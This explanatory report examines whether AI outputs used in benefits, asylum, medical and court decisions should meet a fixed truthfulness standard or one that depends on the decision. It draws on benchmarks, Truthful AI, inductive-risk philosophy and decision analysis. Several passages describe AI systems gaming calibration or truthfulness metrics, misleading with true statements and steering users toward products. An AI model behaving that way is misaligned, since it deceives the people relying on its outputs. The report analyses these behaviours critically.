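# Should the accuracy required of AI outputs depend on the decision they inform?

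## What it means to judge an AI output by the decision it informs

Officials, judges and doctors now sometimes read text produced by large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, before making decisions about other people. Researchers mostly measure these models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and report the share of questions a model answers correctly. That score doesn't depend on how people later use the model. A decision-relative standard judges an output by the decision it informs, and requires more accuracy when a mistake would have worse consequences.

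The choice between the two matters most in a consequential process, meaning a procedure whose result materially affects someone, such as a court case, a diagnosis, a benefit decision or a credit decision. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) draws a similar boundary. It covers automated tools that materially influence a "consequential decision" in education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services, including eligibility for public benefits. The bill distinguishes the developer, who builds a system, from the deployer, who puts it to a particular use. It exempts tools that a person uses solely to summarise, translate or draft material for human review. This report makes no such exception, because a summary that omits a key fact can change a benefit decision just as a bad score can.

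### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Truth is a property of individual statements, and whether a statement fits the facts doesn't depend on the reader's purpose. Tshilidzi Marwala gives an example in a 2024 opinion piece for the United Nations University, *Never Assume That the Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Information Equals the Truth*. He asked Google's Gemini who Tshianeo Marwala was, and it described a former vice-chancellor of the University of Johannesburg. The description fitted Tshilidzi Marwala well, but Tshianeo Marwala was his grandmother, so the answer was false. Even when every statement is true, an output can omit something important. A summary of an interview, for example, can contain only true sentences and still leave out the one that decides the case.

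The usual measure of an AI system is aggregate accuracy, the share of test questions it answers correctly, with every error counting equally. In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) object to this equal counting because a mistake in a practice algebra problem does little harm, while a wrong medication dose may cause an overdose. Their benchmark of 15,000 questions sets a separate penalty for a wrong answer to each one.

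It also allows for abstention, meaning declining to answer or saying that the answer is not known. In the main version of their scoring, a model gains one point for a right answer or for declining a question that has no definite answer. It loses two points for declining a question it had enough information to answer, since the user must then get help elsewhere. Plain accuracy gives no credit for declining, so an unsure model scores better by guessing.

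A model is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often its claims are true. For example, about 80% of the claims to which it gives 80% confidence should be true. Calibration is different from accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated but often wrong, while one that is right 95% of the time is more accurate but overconfident if it always states 100%. Calibration can also vary from question to question, so a developer can't measure it just once. *TypedBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that return decisions with probabilities, found that a single model can be too confident on one question and too hesitant on another.

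Whether an output is good enough for a given act depends on the error cost, which lies outside the output. The error cost is the loss from acting on a wrong output, measured against the gain from acting on a right one. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which someone must either act or hold back, and acting is right only if some condition holds, such as a claimant being ineligible. Acting when the condition is false has one cost, and holding back when it is true has another. If *p* is the probability that the condition holds, the expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) times the first cost, and the expected cost of holding back is *p* times the second. The sensible choice is the one with the lower expected cost, so the two costs together set a confidence threshold, the probability above which acting is worth the risk.

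The same AI output, and the same 80% confidence that a claimant is ineligible, may therefore be enough for an official to send a letter asking for another document but not enough to refuse the claim.

### Three models and a thousand claims

Suppose a benefits agency tests three models on the same 1,000 claims. The models make two kinds of mistake. A clerical error, such as a wrong date on a letter, costs 1 unit to correct. A wrongful refusal, where an entitled person gets nothing, costs 50 units.

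| Model | Clerical errors | Wrongful refusals | Aggregate accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 | 2 | 95% | 48 + (2 × 50) = 148 |
| B | 30 | 20 | 95% | 30 + (20 × 50) = 1,030 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 90% | 100 |

Models A and B are equally accurate, but B does about seven times as much damage. Model C is the least accurate of the three and does the least damage. An agency that bought a model based on accuracy alone would reject C and have no reason to prefer A to B.

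The accuracy column also weights errors, giving each one a weight of 1. If a wrongful refusal were no more harmful than a wrong date, the weighted error total would be 50 each for A and B and 100 for C, and the accuracy ranking would be correct.

Calibration, at least in its crudest form, doesn't help the agency either. If models A and B both gave every decision a 95% probability of being correct, both would be perfectly calibrated over the thousand claims, but a caseworker couldn't tell from that figure which model was the dangerous one or which files held the wrongful refusals. Probabilities help when they vary between claims in a way that picks out the likely mistakes.

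Abstention could reduce the total cost further. Suppose Model B passes 100 claims to a human caseworker, including the 20 it would have wrongly refused and 80 it would have decided correctly. If each transfer costs 2 units and the caseworker decides every claim correctly, B's total cost falls from 1,030 to 230 (30 for the clerical errors and 200 for the transfers). Its accuracy also falls, from 95% to 87%, because it now decides only 870 of the 1,000 claims correctly by itself.

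### Where AI text already feeds decisions

The numbers in the benefits example are invented, but there is a similar real case. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses a language model to summarise transcripts of asylum interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that in pilots held in 2024, caseworkers with the summaries got through a transcript 23 minutes (32%) faster on average. Before the caseworkers used the summaries, technical specialists read every one and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete.

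The Home Office did not publish how serious the faults were. The nine per cent of summaries with faults could have misspelt village names or left out accounts of torture, and an omission of that kind would matter far more to a person seeking asylum. The evaluation compared a sample of decisions made with and without the tool and found similar quality. But the specialists had already removed the summaries they judged faulty, so the comparison shows little about how a faulty summary affects a decision.

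The Home Office's AI tool for summarising asylum interviews went into regular use in April 2026. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026), a blog post that draws on official disclosures, reports that specialists have since checked 203 summaries. Of these, 139 passed and 45 failed, which leaves 19 unaccounted for. A summary fails if it is useless as a "case-orientation aid" or scores too low on factual consistency. The checkers also score whether it left out the most important facts of the interview, but a summary cannot fail because of a bad score on that point.

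So the Home Office does, in a way, already judge these outputs by their use. It has named a modest use, helping a caseworker find their way into a file, and set the test to match. Whether that test is strict enough depends on whether caseworkers use the summary only for that purpose. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing that calls for the tool's suspension, objects that caseworkers have no duty to verify its output against the original. In *Asylum* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, Norris, the minister then responsible, replied to a question about faulty summaries by pointing out that decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding. These statements can both be correct, because a caseworker can read a transcript without comparing the summary with it line by line.

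Much of the text AI produces in medicine is also paperwork. The American Medical Association's *Physician AI sentiment report* (2026) found that 30% of physicians use AI to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 28% use it to summarise patients' charts, up from 12% in 2024. Only 17% use it to assist with diagnosis. But a doctor may base treatment on a chart summary, and some clinical researchers have begun to record how serious an error is as well as whether there is one. In the pilot behind *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used software that listens to a consultation and drafts the visit note. They assessed 356 of the 7,545 drafts and rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if left uncorrected.

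An error rate is more useful to a hospital when it separates out the errors that could affect a patient's diagnosis or care. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues of 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes. The rate of hallucinations, statements with no basis in the original data, was 1.47%, and 44% of those could have affected diagnosis or care. That is roughly one sentence in 150. Omissions were more than twice as common as hallucinations, at 3.45%.

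Courts are at an earlier stage. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey sent to a random sample of 502 US federal judges in December 2025, of whom 112 replied. More than 60% of the respondents had used an AI tool in their judicial work, most often for legal research, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily. Because the response rate was 22.3%, the true shares could be well above or below these figures, since judges with strong views on AI may have been more or less willing to answer.

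### Four positions, and where they part

There are roughly four views on what to require of AI outputs that inform decisions. The first is that a false statement is a defect wherever it appears, and developers should hold their systems to one standard of truthfulness for all uses. The second is a decision-relative standard, under which the required accuracy rises with the harm an error would cause, so a summary used in an asylum decision must pass a stricter test than one used in a newsletter. The third is that the system should attach a calibrated probability to each claim and let users set their own confidence thresholds. The fourth, which many institutions already rely on, is that a competent person should check the output before anyone acts on it, so the quality of the check matters more than the quality of the draft.

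Much of the disagreement is about whether models with better benchmark scores also make fewer serious mistakes. If they do, a single score is a simple and adequate guide, and the gap between Models A and B exists only because the numbers were made up. Lei and colleagues found that real models with similar accuracy can differ substantially once errors are weighted by how serious they are. However, the weights come mainly from language models' judgements about which failures would be worse, with human ratings of selected questions as a check, and not from records of actual harm. *TypedBench* reports a related result on a task of assigning priority to tickets. Whenever rating a ticket too low was penalised more than rating it too high, acting on the probabilities of the two most accurate models gave worse results than simply taking their top answers.

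How models respond to stakes also matters. If a model becomes more careful when the request makes the consequences plain, a deployer can get a stricter standard by asking for it. If it doesn't, the deployer has to add other safeguards, such as sending every proposed refusal to a caseworker. The usefulness of human review depends on how many errors reviewers catch. An error that passes review and reaches the decision does the same damage as if nobody had looked. Lawyers, for example, have already given judges citations to cases that AI systems invented.

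Institutions may not be able to apply a variable standard, because it requires work that a single standard mostly avoids. They have to sort uses by their stakes, write a test for each context of use (the specific question an output helps to answer, and its role beside other evidence), and notice when a text written for one purpose is used for another.

People may also disagree about who should decide how much each kind of error matters, and better measurement won't settle that. In the benefits example, Model C does the least damage only if a wrongful refusal does more than 26 times as much harm as a clerical error. At 20 times, Model A does better, with a total of 88 against Model C's 100. An agency that counts only its own expenses, such as reopening the file and perhaps handling an appeal, could easily arrive at 20. A claimant who has missed the rent would put the figure a good deal higher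 and would want Model C.

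## The case for one standard of truthfulness whatever the use

People who favour one standard for all uses want to judge an AI output by whether it is true, not by its consequences. They argue that people can accept this standard even when they disagree about the harm an error would do. A benefits agency and a claimant, for example, may never agree on how bad a wrongful refusal is, but they can still agree that the text in front of the caseworker shouldn't contain statements that are probably false.

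Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the fullest version of this view in *Truthful AI* (2021). They considered a rule against damaging falsehoods, which would work much like a decision-relative standard, but decided against starting there. An enforcer would have to show that a statement did damage, which means tracing events well beyond the statement. The rule would also miss indirect harm, and harm to people who never realised that a statement had deceived them. A refused asylum seeker, for instance, may never learn which sentence of a summary influenced the caseworker. Evans and colleagues expect that checking whether a sentence is true will usually take much less work than checking whether it harmed anyone.

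### What counts as a negligent falsehood

Evans and colleagues would penalise only statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. They call these negligent falsehoods, regardless of why the system made them. A ban on all false statements wouldn't work, because nobody, including the people enforcing it, knows everything that is false. If a normally reliable medical reference work misprints a dose and a model repeats it, the statement is false but not negligent. If the reference work is right and the model gives a different dose, the statement is probably negligent.

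To decide what was feasible, evaluators could compare a system with similar ones. Evans and colleagues imagine an AI salesperson claiming that a hat blocks almost all ultraviolet light, when it blocks only the UVB part. The claim is negligent if almost every similar system would give a more truthful answer about the same hat, or answer "I don't know". This comparison fails when one system dominates a market, or when every seller has the same incentive to make its system exaggerate. Evaluators could instead give each statement an accuracy score between 0 and 1 and train a set of benchmark systems to estimate those scores. A statement would be negligent if the evaluators and the benchmark systems both scored it below a set threshold. Under either method, the standard rises as AI improves. A system's limited ability would not excuse a negligent statement, since a company could otherwise escape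 blame by deploying a weak model.

The test applies to what a model asserts, so a model can always pass by abstaining or expressing uncertainty. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) sets a stricter rule for machines that address the public. They may state a claim flatly only when they have a certificate, meaning a justification that warrants it, and must otherwise answer "Undetermined".

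Evans and colleagues suggest that people may want a stricter standard for AI that gives legal information than for AI that recommends television programmes, with some minimum that could cover all commercial uses. The strongest form of the case for one standard therefore sets a fixed minimum for every use and allows stricter rules in particular fields.

### Why ask more of AI than of people

Laws against human falsehood often require intent to deceive, demonstrable harm, or both. Evans and colleagues would require neither for AI. It is unclear what it would mean for a language model to intend to deceive, and a model has no social standing to lose. AI also lets a person try to deceive millions of people without accomplices who might expose the scheme.

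A high standard may also have fewer drawbacks when applied to machines than to people. Developers might eventually build systems that can't be made to lie even by the organisation deploying them. An evaluator could record and check everything a system says, which would be intolerable surveillance of a person. And a badly written rule for AI would still leave people free to say what they like.

Two kinds of institution would judge truthfulness. A certifier would test a system before release, and an adjudicator would rule on challenged statements afterwards. Each makes up for a weakness in the other. The certifier can act before anyone relies on the system, but its test conversations may not resemble real ones, and it needs some assurance that the company has deployed the system it submitted. The adjudicator works from real conversations but can act only after a falsehood has been told. To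 keep costs down, software could screen most of the suspicious statements, leaving a few difficult ones to expert panels or juries.

All of this was a sketch, as its designers acknowledged. In *AMA on Truthful AI*, an online question-and-answer session about the paper, one of them thought it plausible that regulation would do good but couldn't say in exactly which circumstances it should apply.

### Speakers who can't see their audience

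Philosophers of science have a separate argument for a fixed standard. It concerns inductive risk, the risk of being wrong in accepting a claim on incomplete evidence. Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to weigh the consequences of error when they decide whether the evidence is good enough. *Inductive risk and the contexts of communication* (John, 2015) treats this as a claim about what scientists owe the people they address, and argues that it doesn't apply when they address the public.

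John's case study is research on neonicotinoids, insecticides suspected of harming bees. A scientist advising one official can ask what depends on the answer, but one addressing the public speaks to people with different stakes and can't know everything that is at stake for them. John concludes that scientists speaking to the public should keep to a fixed, high standard.

The standard should be high as well as fixed. Suppose a beekeeper would move the hives if a pesticide were 60% likely to be harmful, while a farmer would give up the pesticide only at 90%. If scientists call it harmful only when they are at least 95% sure, both can act on the announcement. If they announce at 60%, the farmer can't tell whether the evidence is strong enough. The high standard is worse for the beekeeper, though, because when the probability is 80%, the scientists announce nothing, and the beekeeper would have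 wanted to know.

John (2019), in *Epistemic risk paternalism*, warns that scientists who let values settle such questions may use values that their audience doesn't share, a problem he calls "epistemic risk misalignment".

John's argument is about scientists and only partly applies to AI. A developer releasing a general-purpose model can't foresee everyone who will rely on it, and those people may not even know they are relying on AI. Evans and colleagues describe a trusting person repeating a machine's statement, which a Wikipedia article then cites and which ends up as research for a book. But they also expect AI to hold personalised conversations with millions of people, and in a conversation a model can ask what the answer is for. A deployer that uses a model for one task, such as summarising asylum interviews, already knows what the output is for, so it can't justify ignoring the stakes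 by saying it doesn't know them.

### Careless speech and a duty to tell the truth

The harm from false AI text may also be too diffuse to notice in any single decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, worry less about glaring inventions than about small errors and oversimplifications in a confident tone. They use the term "careless speech" for responses to factual questions that an average user would reasonably take as true and that contain errors or inventions, draw on a single school of thought where there are well-established others, or are correct but incomplete. In one of their examples, ChatGPT wrongly says that EU data protection law requires explicit consent for all processing of personal data.

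Wachter and colleagues argue that small mistakes accumulate and slowly degrade what a society knows. If they are right, a standard that depends on the decision at hand would miss this harm. A slightly wrong answer to a student's question does almost no damage by itself, so the standard would require little accuracy in that answer or in the next million like it. However, they don't measure the cumulative harm, and they say it is hard to measure. Their argument therefore supports setting a minimum standard but gives a regulator no basis for deciding how high it should be.

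They also searched EU law for a duty to tell the truth and found only scattered duties. These are often vague and mostly bind particular professions, sectors or state institutions, rarely private companies. Laws on harmful speech cover things like defamation, discrimination and threats to public safety, but not a subtly misleading answer about history. In the most promising precedent they found, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions in its search engine.

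Wachter and colleagues propose a new legal duty for companies that provide language models, whether general-purpose models or commercial products built on them. Providers would have to reduce careless speech, make their sources more varied and representative, and align their models with the truth through open, democratic processes.

This duty would cover outputs that the ban on negligent falsehoods permits. A summary of an asylum interview that omits an account of torture but is otherwise true contains no negligent falsehood. It could well be careless speech, though, because the caseworker would reasonably take it as a fair account of the interview. Covering omissions also makes the wider duty harder to enforce, because someone has to decide what a complete answer would have contained.

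### Comparison, gaming and small losses

A common standard also has practical advantages. Buyers can compare two models without first working out how much harm each possible mistake might do. Deployers have less to gain from understating the importance of their use. Under a fixed minimum, an asylum summary that misstated what an applicant said could fail even if the Home Office meant it only as a guide to the file. The minimum would also protect people whose losses a deployer would rate as small, even before it was settled who should decide how serious an error is.

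These advantages depend on how evaluators measure truthfulness. Evans and colleagues point out that if evaluators divide the number of falsehoods by the number of claims, a developer can improve the result by making the system state a lot of obvious truths. If evaluators average accuracy scores instead, a few half-truths can outweigh an outright falsehood. Evans and colleagues suggest scoring the falsity of each claim as (1 − accuracy)^*a*, where a higher *a* gives more weight to the worst falsehoods. If a half-truth has an accuracy of 0.5 and an outright falsehood has an accuracy of 0, one outright falsehood counts as much as two half-truths when *a* is 1 and as much as sixteen when *a* is 4.

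A system can also game calibration. If it gave 90% confidence to nine claims it could tell were true and one it could tell was false, it would be perfectly calibrated over the ten, even though the false claim might be the only one that mattered. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) points out that a model that invents answers can get the same accuracy score as one that honestly declines to answer, because plain accuracy gives no credit for declining.

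All these faults are reasons not to rely on a single score, but they aren't objections to a rule that applies to each statement separately, because under that rule a negligent statement is a violation however many other statements are true.

### When accuracy breeds too much trust

Li, Yi and Chen (2025) argue in *Beyond Accuracy* that regulators who concentrate on accuracy have misdiagnosed the problem. They describe an "accuracy paradox", in which efforts to make models more accurate can worsen some harms or create new ones. For example, people might trust a model more as it improves and check it less, which would make them less likely to notice the mistakes that remain.

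A more accurate model can let more mistakes into decisions if its users check less, but this isn't inevitable. Suppose a model that is 90% accurate gives 1,000 answers. It makes 100 mistakes, and if users catch 80, the other 20 get into decisions. A 97% accurate model makes only 30 mistakes, but if its users have stopped checking, all 30 get through. At 99% accuracy, only 10 would get through even if users checked nothing. Whether better accuracy does harm therefore depends on how much less users check, and the argument of Li and colleagues, which is mainly conceptual, doesn't establish that.

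A fixed minimum, like a single score, could lead to over-trust, because people might stop checking an AI that has been certified as truthful. Evans and colleagues concede that their standards could lead people to rely on AI for bigger decisions, which would make the occasional falsehood more damaging. They still expect total harm to fall, and they recommend further safeguards or independent checks where the stakes are high. This recommendation in effect adds a standard that depends on the decision to the fixed minimum.

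Li and colleagues also fear that a push for accuracy will narrow the range of views people encounter, because developers will train models towards the dominant answer on contested questions. This is a good objection to a benchmark that marks one answer to a political or ethical question as correct, but it is weaker against the minimum that Evans and colleagues propose, which would let a system defend an unpopular view as long as it expressed suitable doubt. Li and colleagues want other safeguards alongside better accuracy.

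### True statements that mislead

Li and colleagues worry largely about output that is "not inaccurate" but still steers people. They cite a user's report that ChatGPT recommended a nutrition programme, with a working purchase link, in a conversation about sushi. An OpenAI engineer attributed such cases to hallucination. Even if every detail of the recommendation was correct, the user had asked about something else.

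AI safety researchers who criticise truthfulness standards similarly argue that a system can mislead someone with a true statement if it can predict the false conclusion the person will draw. For example, a summary of a patient's chart might correctly say that the patient took penicillin without trouble in 2015 but omit an allergic reaction in 2022. A doctor who read it would probably conclude that penicillin was safe for the patient. The critics add that a ban on false statements could make things worse. If developers train a system to persuade and the rules forbid it to lie, the training will favour misleading truths, and the public will be less wary because it has heard that AI no longer lies.

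Evans and colleagues accept that avoiding falsehoods is only part of being truthful, but they chose this narrower target because "don't mislead" is too vague to enforce. Their main remedy is to question the system further, which they call truthfulness amplification. The doctor could ask, "Would I change my mind about this if I read the whole chart?" If the summary was misleading, answering "no" would be a plain falsehood that an adjudicator could punish. This works only if the doctor thinks to ask and the system can answer reliably, and a doctor who uses a summary to save time may not ask further questions or check the chart.

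The objection shows that meeting a fixed minimum standard of truthfulness isn't a sufficient test of an output. It doesn't show that the minimum is useless, unless the misleading truths that replace lies do more harm than the lies would. That could happen with a system built to sell or persuade. It is much less likely with one whose purpose isn't served by misleading its reader, such as a tool for summarising charts.

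### Who decides what is true, and how bad a falsehood is

A fixed standard needs a body to apply it, and Evans and colleagues worry that political interests could capture that body and use it for censorship or propaganda. In the comments on *Truthful AI*, a summary of their paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader argued that fact-checkers already have too much discretion. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, rated as false Donald Trump's claim that there were "no guns whatsoever" at the Capitol riot, but rated as half true Joe Biden's claim that people vaccinated against the coronavirus "cannot spread it to you". The reader thought both claims overstated something roughly right, and that PolitiFact had read only Trump's literally. Someone replied that Trump's claim deserved a somewhat harsher rating because "whatsoever" signals that it is meant literally, and proposed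 grading claims by such wording. Another commenter then disputed the grades this person had given their own examples.

Commenters on the paper *Truthful AI* at the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, discussed letting people choose among competing evaluators. One objected that this could split the internet into rival regimes of censorship and propaganda. Letting people choose would also give up the common standard that was the point of the paper's proposal.

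Finding a trusted judge is as much a problem for a fixed minimum as for a single score. The problem is smallest for claims that any well-informed person would recognise as far from the truth. Evans and colleagues would mainly target those claims, with penalties that rise steeply with the severity of the falsehood.

How false a statement is doesn't reliably predict how much harm it will do. Suppose a doctor prescribes one tablet a day. A discharge note listing 500 tablets a day is much further from the truth than one listing two, but a pharmacist would catch the error if the note listed 500 and might miss it if the note listed two. A fixed minimum standard of accuracy can forbid both errors. But if penalties depend only on how false each statement is, the developer will work hardest to prevent the error that the pharmacist would have caught anyway.

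## The case for letting the decision set the standard

If the accuracy required of an AI output depended on the decision it informs, a developer would have more reason to prevent a wrong dose that a pharmacist might miss. The main argument for judging claims this way is much older than language models and began as a dispute about whether scientists have to make moral judgements to do science.

### How sure is sure enough

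Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists have to make value judgments as part of their work. They accept or reject hypotheses, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely. They therefore have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. People would want to be very sure that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but they would accept weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

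Routine statistics involves the same judgement. Researchers who test at the 5% level accept a one-in-twenty chance of reporting a finding when there is nothing to find. Rudner quoted a statistics textbook's remark that there was "nothing sacred" about the usual levels. He also wondered how sure Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they had thought that was sure enough.

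One objection is that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide whether to accept it. Rudner answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%, which again takes a judgement about the evidence. Richard Jeffrey disagreed, holding that scientists should only assign probabilities. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele grants that the critics had a point but defends Rudner's conclusion with a stronger argument about scientists who advise policymakers.

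Whoever is right about scientists, most AI text comes without probabilities. A summary that reads "the claimant was abroad in March" presents this as settled. Some level of confidence was enough for that sentence to appear, whether or not anybody chose the level. Rudner thought that scientists who make such choices without noticing leave part of their method "scientifically out of control". A deployer does the same if it never asks how likely a model's unqualified statements are to be true.

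### Choices hidden inside the evidence

Rudner wrote about the moment when a scientist accepts a hypothesis. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that the same risk of error arises earlier, when scientists choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results. Her examples come from research on dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants.

In one influential study, toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin for two years and examined slides of their livers. Douglas compares three readings of the same slides from female rats. At the middle dose, the Dow toxicologists found tumours in 20 of 50 rats in 1978. A pathologist who reread the slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 found tumours in 27. In 1990, seven pathologists working at the request of the paper industry found them in 9, after settling disagreements by majority vote. Maine relaxed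 its dioxin rules after the 1990 reading.

A pathologist who can't tell whether a growth is cancerous still has to classify it as cancerous or not. Counting every borderline case as harmless makes dioxin look safer than it may be, which puts the public at risk, while counting every one as cancer may burden industry with needless regulation. Hiding the doses from the pathologists wouldn't have solved the problem, because the higher doses also caused liver damage visible on the slides.

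Interpreting the counts also required a choice. At the lowest dose the rats had no significant excess of tumours, which could mean either that small amounts of dioxin are safe or that the study was too small, since 50 rats per dose can't reveal one extra cancer in every hundred animals. Countries that assumed a safe dose set their limits about 100 times higher than countries that didn't, such as the United States.

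Some philosophers would leave it to the people who apply the science to weigh the consequences of error. Douglas replies that those users can't weigh risks they never hear about. A regulator who receives a tumour count doesn't learn which slides were borderline or which way the pathologist leaned.

A caseworker who receives an AI summary of a 50-page interview has the same difficulty. The summary may present a hesitant answer as a contradiction or omit a passing mention of detention, and the caseworker can't tell from reading it. Even an accurate probability beside every sentence wouldn't show what was left out. Because the caseworker can't correct for choices the summary doesn't show, there is good reason to set the standard before the model writes it.

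Douglas limits her claim. She thinks the consequences of error have no bearing where there is almost no uncertainty, or where a mistake would affect nobody outside the research, as in some work on beams of atoms. They also never count as evidence. A caseworker's fear of wrongly refusing somebody is a reason to demand stronger proof of ineligibility, but it doesn't make the person any more likely to be eligible.

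Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, concede that critics have damaged some versions of the argument, but maintain that inquiry still involves trade-offs no formal method can resolve. The pathologist can use a formula to decide which way to lean, but somebody must first decide how a needless regulation compares with a missed cancer, which the formula can't determine.

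Some philosophers apply a similar idea to knowledge itself. *Pragmatic Encroachment* notes that Rudner wrote only about accepting a hypothesis, whereas Jason Stanley, Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath hold that whether people know something depends partly on their practical situation. Suppose someone remembers that a bank opens on Saturdays. On this view, they may know it if they only want to deposit some cash, but not if missing the deposit would mean losing their house. Fantl and McGrath originally argued that if people know something, their remaining doubt makes no difference to what they should do, while Stanley put more weight on the stakes. Anderson and Hawthorne, in *Knowledge, Practical Adequacy, and Stakes* (2019), object that these two ideas don't fit together well. If checking takes no time or effort, for example, a small doubt can be worth removing even when little is at stake.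 Baumann (2024), in *What's A(t) Stake?*, complains that philosophers have hardly examined what "stakes" means, and distinguishes the stakes of events, of knowledge and of actions. McGrath, in *Defeating pragmatic encroachment?*, explores how a critic could agree that knowledge is good enough to act on but deny that it varies with the stakes. An agency doesn't need to settle this dispute, because a customer who could lose their house should check the opening hours whether or not philosophers would say they already know them.

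### From the cost of a mistake to a threshold

Rudner gave no formula for turning the seriousness of a mistake into a required level of confidence, but there is a simple one. Suppose a system can answer a question or stay silent. A right answer gains 1, a wrong answer loses *L*, and silence gains 0. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average gain from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

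Answering is better than silence when this is greater than 0. Multiplying out gives *p* − *L* + *pL* > 0, or *p*(1 + *L*) > *L*, so the system should answer when

*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*)

An answer is worth giving when its probability of being right is above a confidence threshold. The threshold depends on *L*, the loss from a wrong answer divided by the gain from a right one. It is 0.5 when *L* = 1, 0.75 when *L* = 3, and 0.9 when *L* = 9. An answer that is 80% likely to be right is worth giving as long as *L* is below 4.

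In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, on theoretical work with three colleagues, Vempala recommends scoring models this way, with 1 for a correct answer, 0 for expressing uncertainty and a negative score for a mistake. Aggregate accuracy amounts to setting *L* to 0, which makes the threshold 0 as well, so it rewards guessing. It is therefore the right standard only for decisions in which a wrong answer does no more harm than no answer.

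Declining to answer also has a downside if somebody else must then find the answer. If passing a question to a caseworker carries a penalty of *s*, the threshold falls to (*L* − *s*) / (1 + *L*). With *L* at 9 and *s* at 1, the system should answer at 80% confidence instead of 90%. The required confidence thus depends on what would happen if the system declined, as well as on the harm a wrong answer would do. A clinic that can easily phone a specialist should require higher confidence from a chatbot than a clinic that can't, even for the same patient.

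### What a tool is worth to an agency

A user can apply a threshold to decide whether to act on an answer they already have. But an agency choosing between two tools needs to know how much each would improve its decisions. In 1966, Ronald Howard, a pioneer of decision analysis, showed how to calculate this, using the example of a construction company that could pay a spy to reveal the lowest rival bid for a contract.

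The value of a piece of information is how much the expected outcome improves if the decision-maker sees it before choosing. To calculate it, the decision-maker finds the best choice for each thing the information might reveal, averages the outcomes of those choices according to how likely each finding is, and subtracts the expected outcome of the best choice without the information. If a company would make the same bid whatever its spy reported, the report would be worth nothing, however accurate it was.

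Suppose that one benefit claimant in five is ineligible, and that an agency with no tool approves everyone. Two tools are on offer, each of which flags claimants who may be ineligible. Tool 1 flags 80% of ineligible claimants and 10% of eligible ones. Tool 2 flags 30% and 0.2%. On 10,000 claims, they would do this:

| | Tool 1 | Tool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible claimants flagged, out of 2,000 | 1,600 | 600 |
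| Eligible claimants flagged, out of 8,000 | 800 | 16 |
| Aggregate accuracy | (1,600 + 7,200) / 10,000 = 88.0% | (600 + 7,984) / 10,000 = 85.8% |
| Chance that a flagged claimant is ineligible | 1,600 / 2,400 = 67% | 600 / 616 = 97% |
| Chance that an unflagged claimant is ineligible | 400 / 7,600 = 5% | 1,400 / 9,384 = 15% |

If a wrongful approval and a wrongful refusal each count as a loss of 1, approving all 10,000 claims produces a loss of 2,000. The threshold for refusing a claim is 50%, so the agency should refuse everyone its tool flags, whichever tool it buys. Tool 1 produces 800 wrongful refusals and 400 wrongful approvals, for a loss of 1,200. That is 800 less than approving everyone, or 0.080 per case. Tool 2 produces 16 wrongful refusals and 1,400 wrongful approvals, for a loss of 1,416. That is 584 less than approving everyone, or 0.058 per case. Tool 1 is the better buy, as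 its accuracy suggests.

Now suppose a wrongful refusal costs 9 and a wrongful approval still costs 1. Refusing an ineligible claimant avoids a loss of 1, and refusing an eligible one causes a loss of 9, so the agency should refuse only when it is more than 90% sure. A flag from Tool 1 makes it only 67% sure. The agency should therefore approve flagged claims, as it would have done without the tool, so Tool 1 is worth 0. A flag from Tool 2 makes the agency 97% sure. Acting on it leads to 16 wrongful refusals at 9 each and 1,400 wrongful approvals at 1 each, a total loss of 144 + 1,400 = 1,544. This is 456 less than the loss from approving every claim, a saving of 0.046 per case.

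Tool 2, the less accurate tool, is now the only one worth having, and it overtakes Tool 1 well before the cost of a wrongful refusal reaches 9. If a wrongful refusal costs *c*, Tool 1 saves 1,600 − 800*c* over the 10,000 claims, and Tool 2 saves 600 − 16*c*. The two are equal when *c* is about 1.28. Tool 1 stops saving anything when *c* reaches 2, and Tool 2 when *c* reaches 37.5.

### When one tool is better for everyone

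An agency can sometimes rank two tools without knowing how harmful their mistakes would be. According to Blackwell's theorem, one source of evidence is at least as good as another for every possible decision only when adding random noise to the first could produce results just like those of the second. Blackwell (1951) proved this in *Comparison of Experiments* for questions with two possible answers, such as whether a claimant is eligible. Other mathematicians extended the proof, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed a remaining restriction to experiments with a finite number of outcomes.

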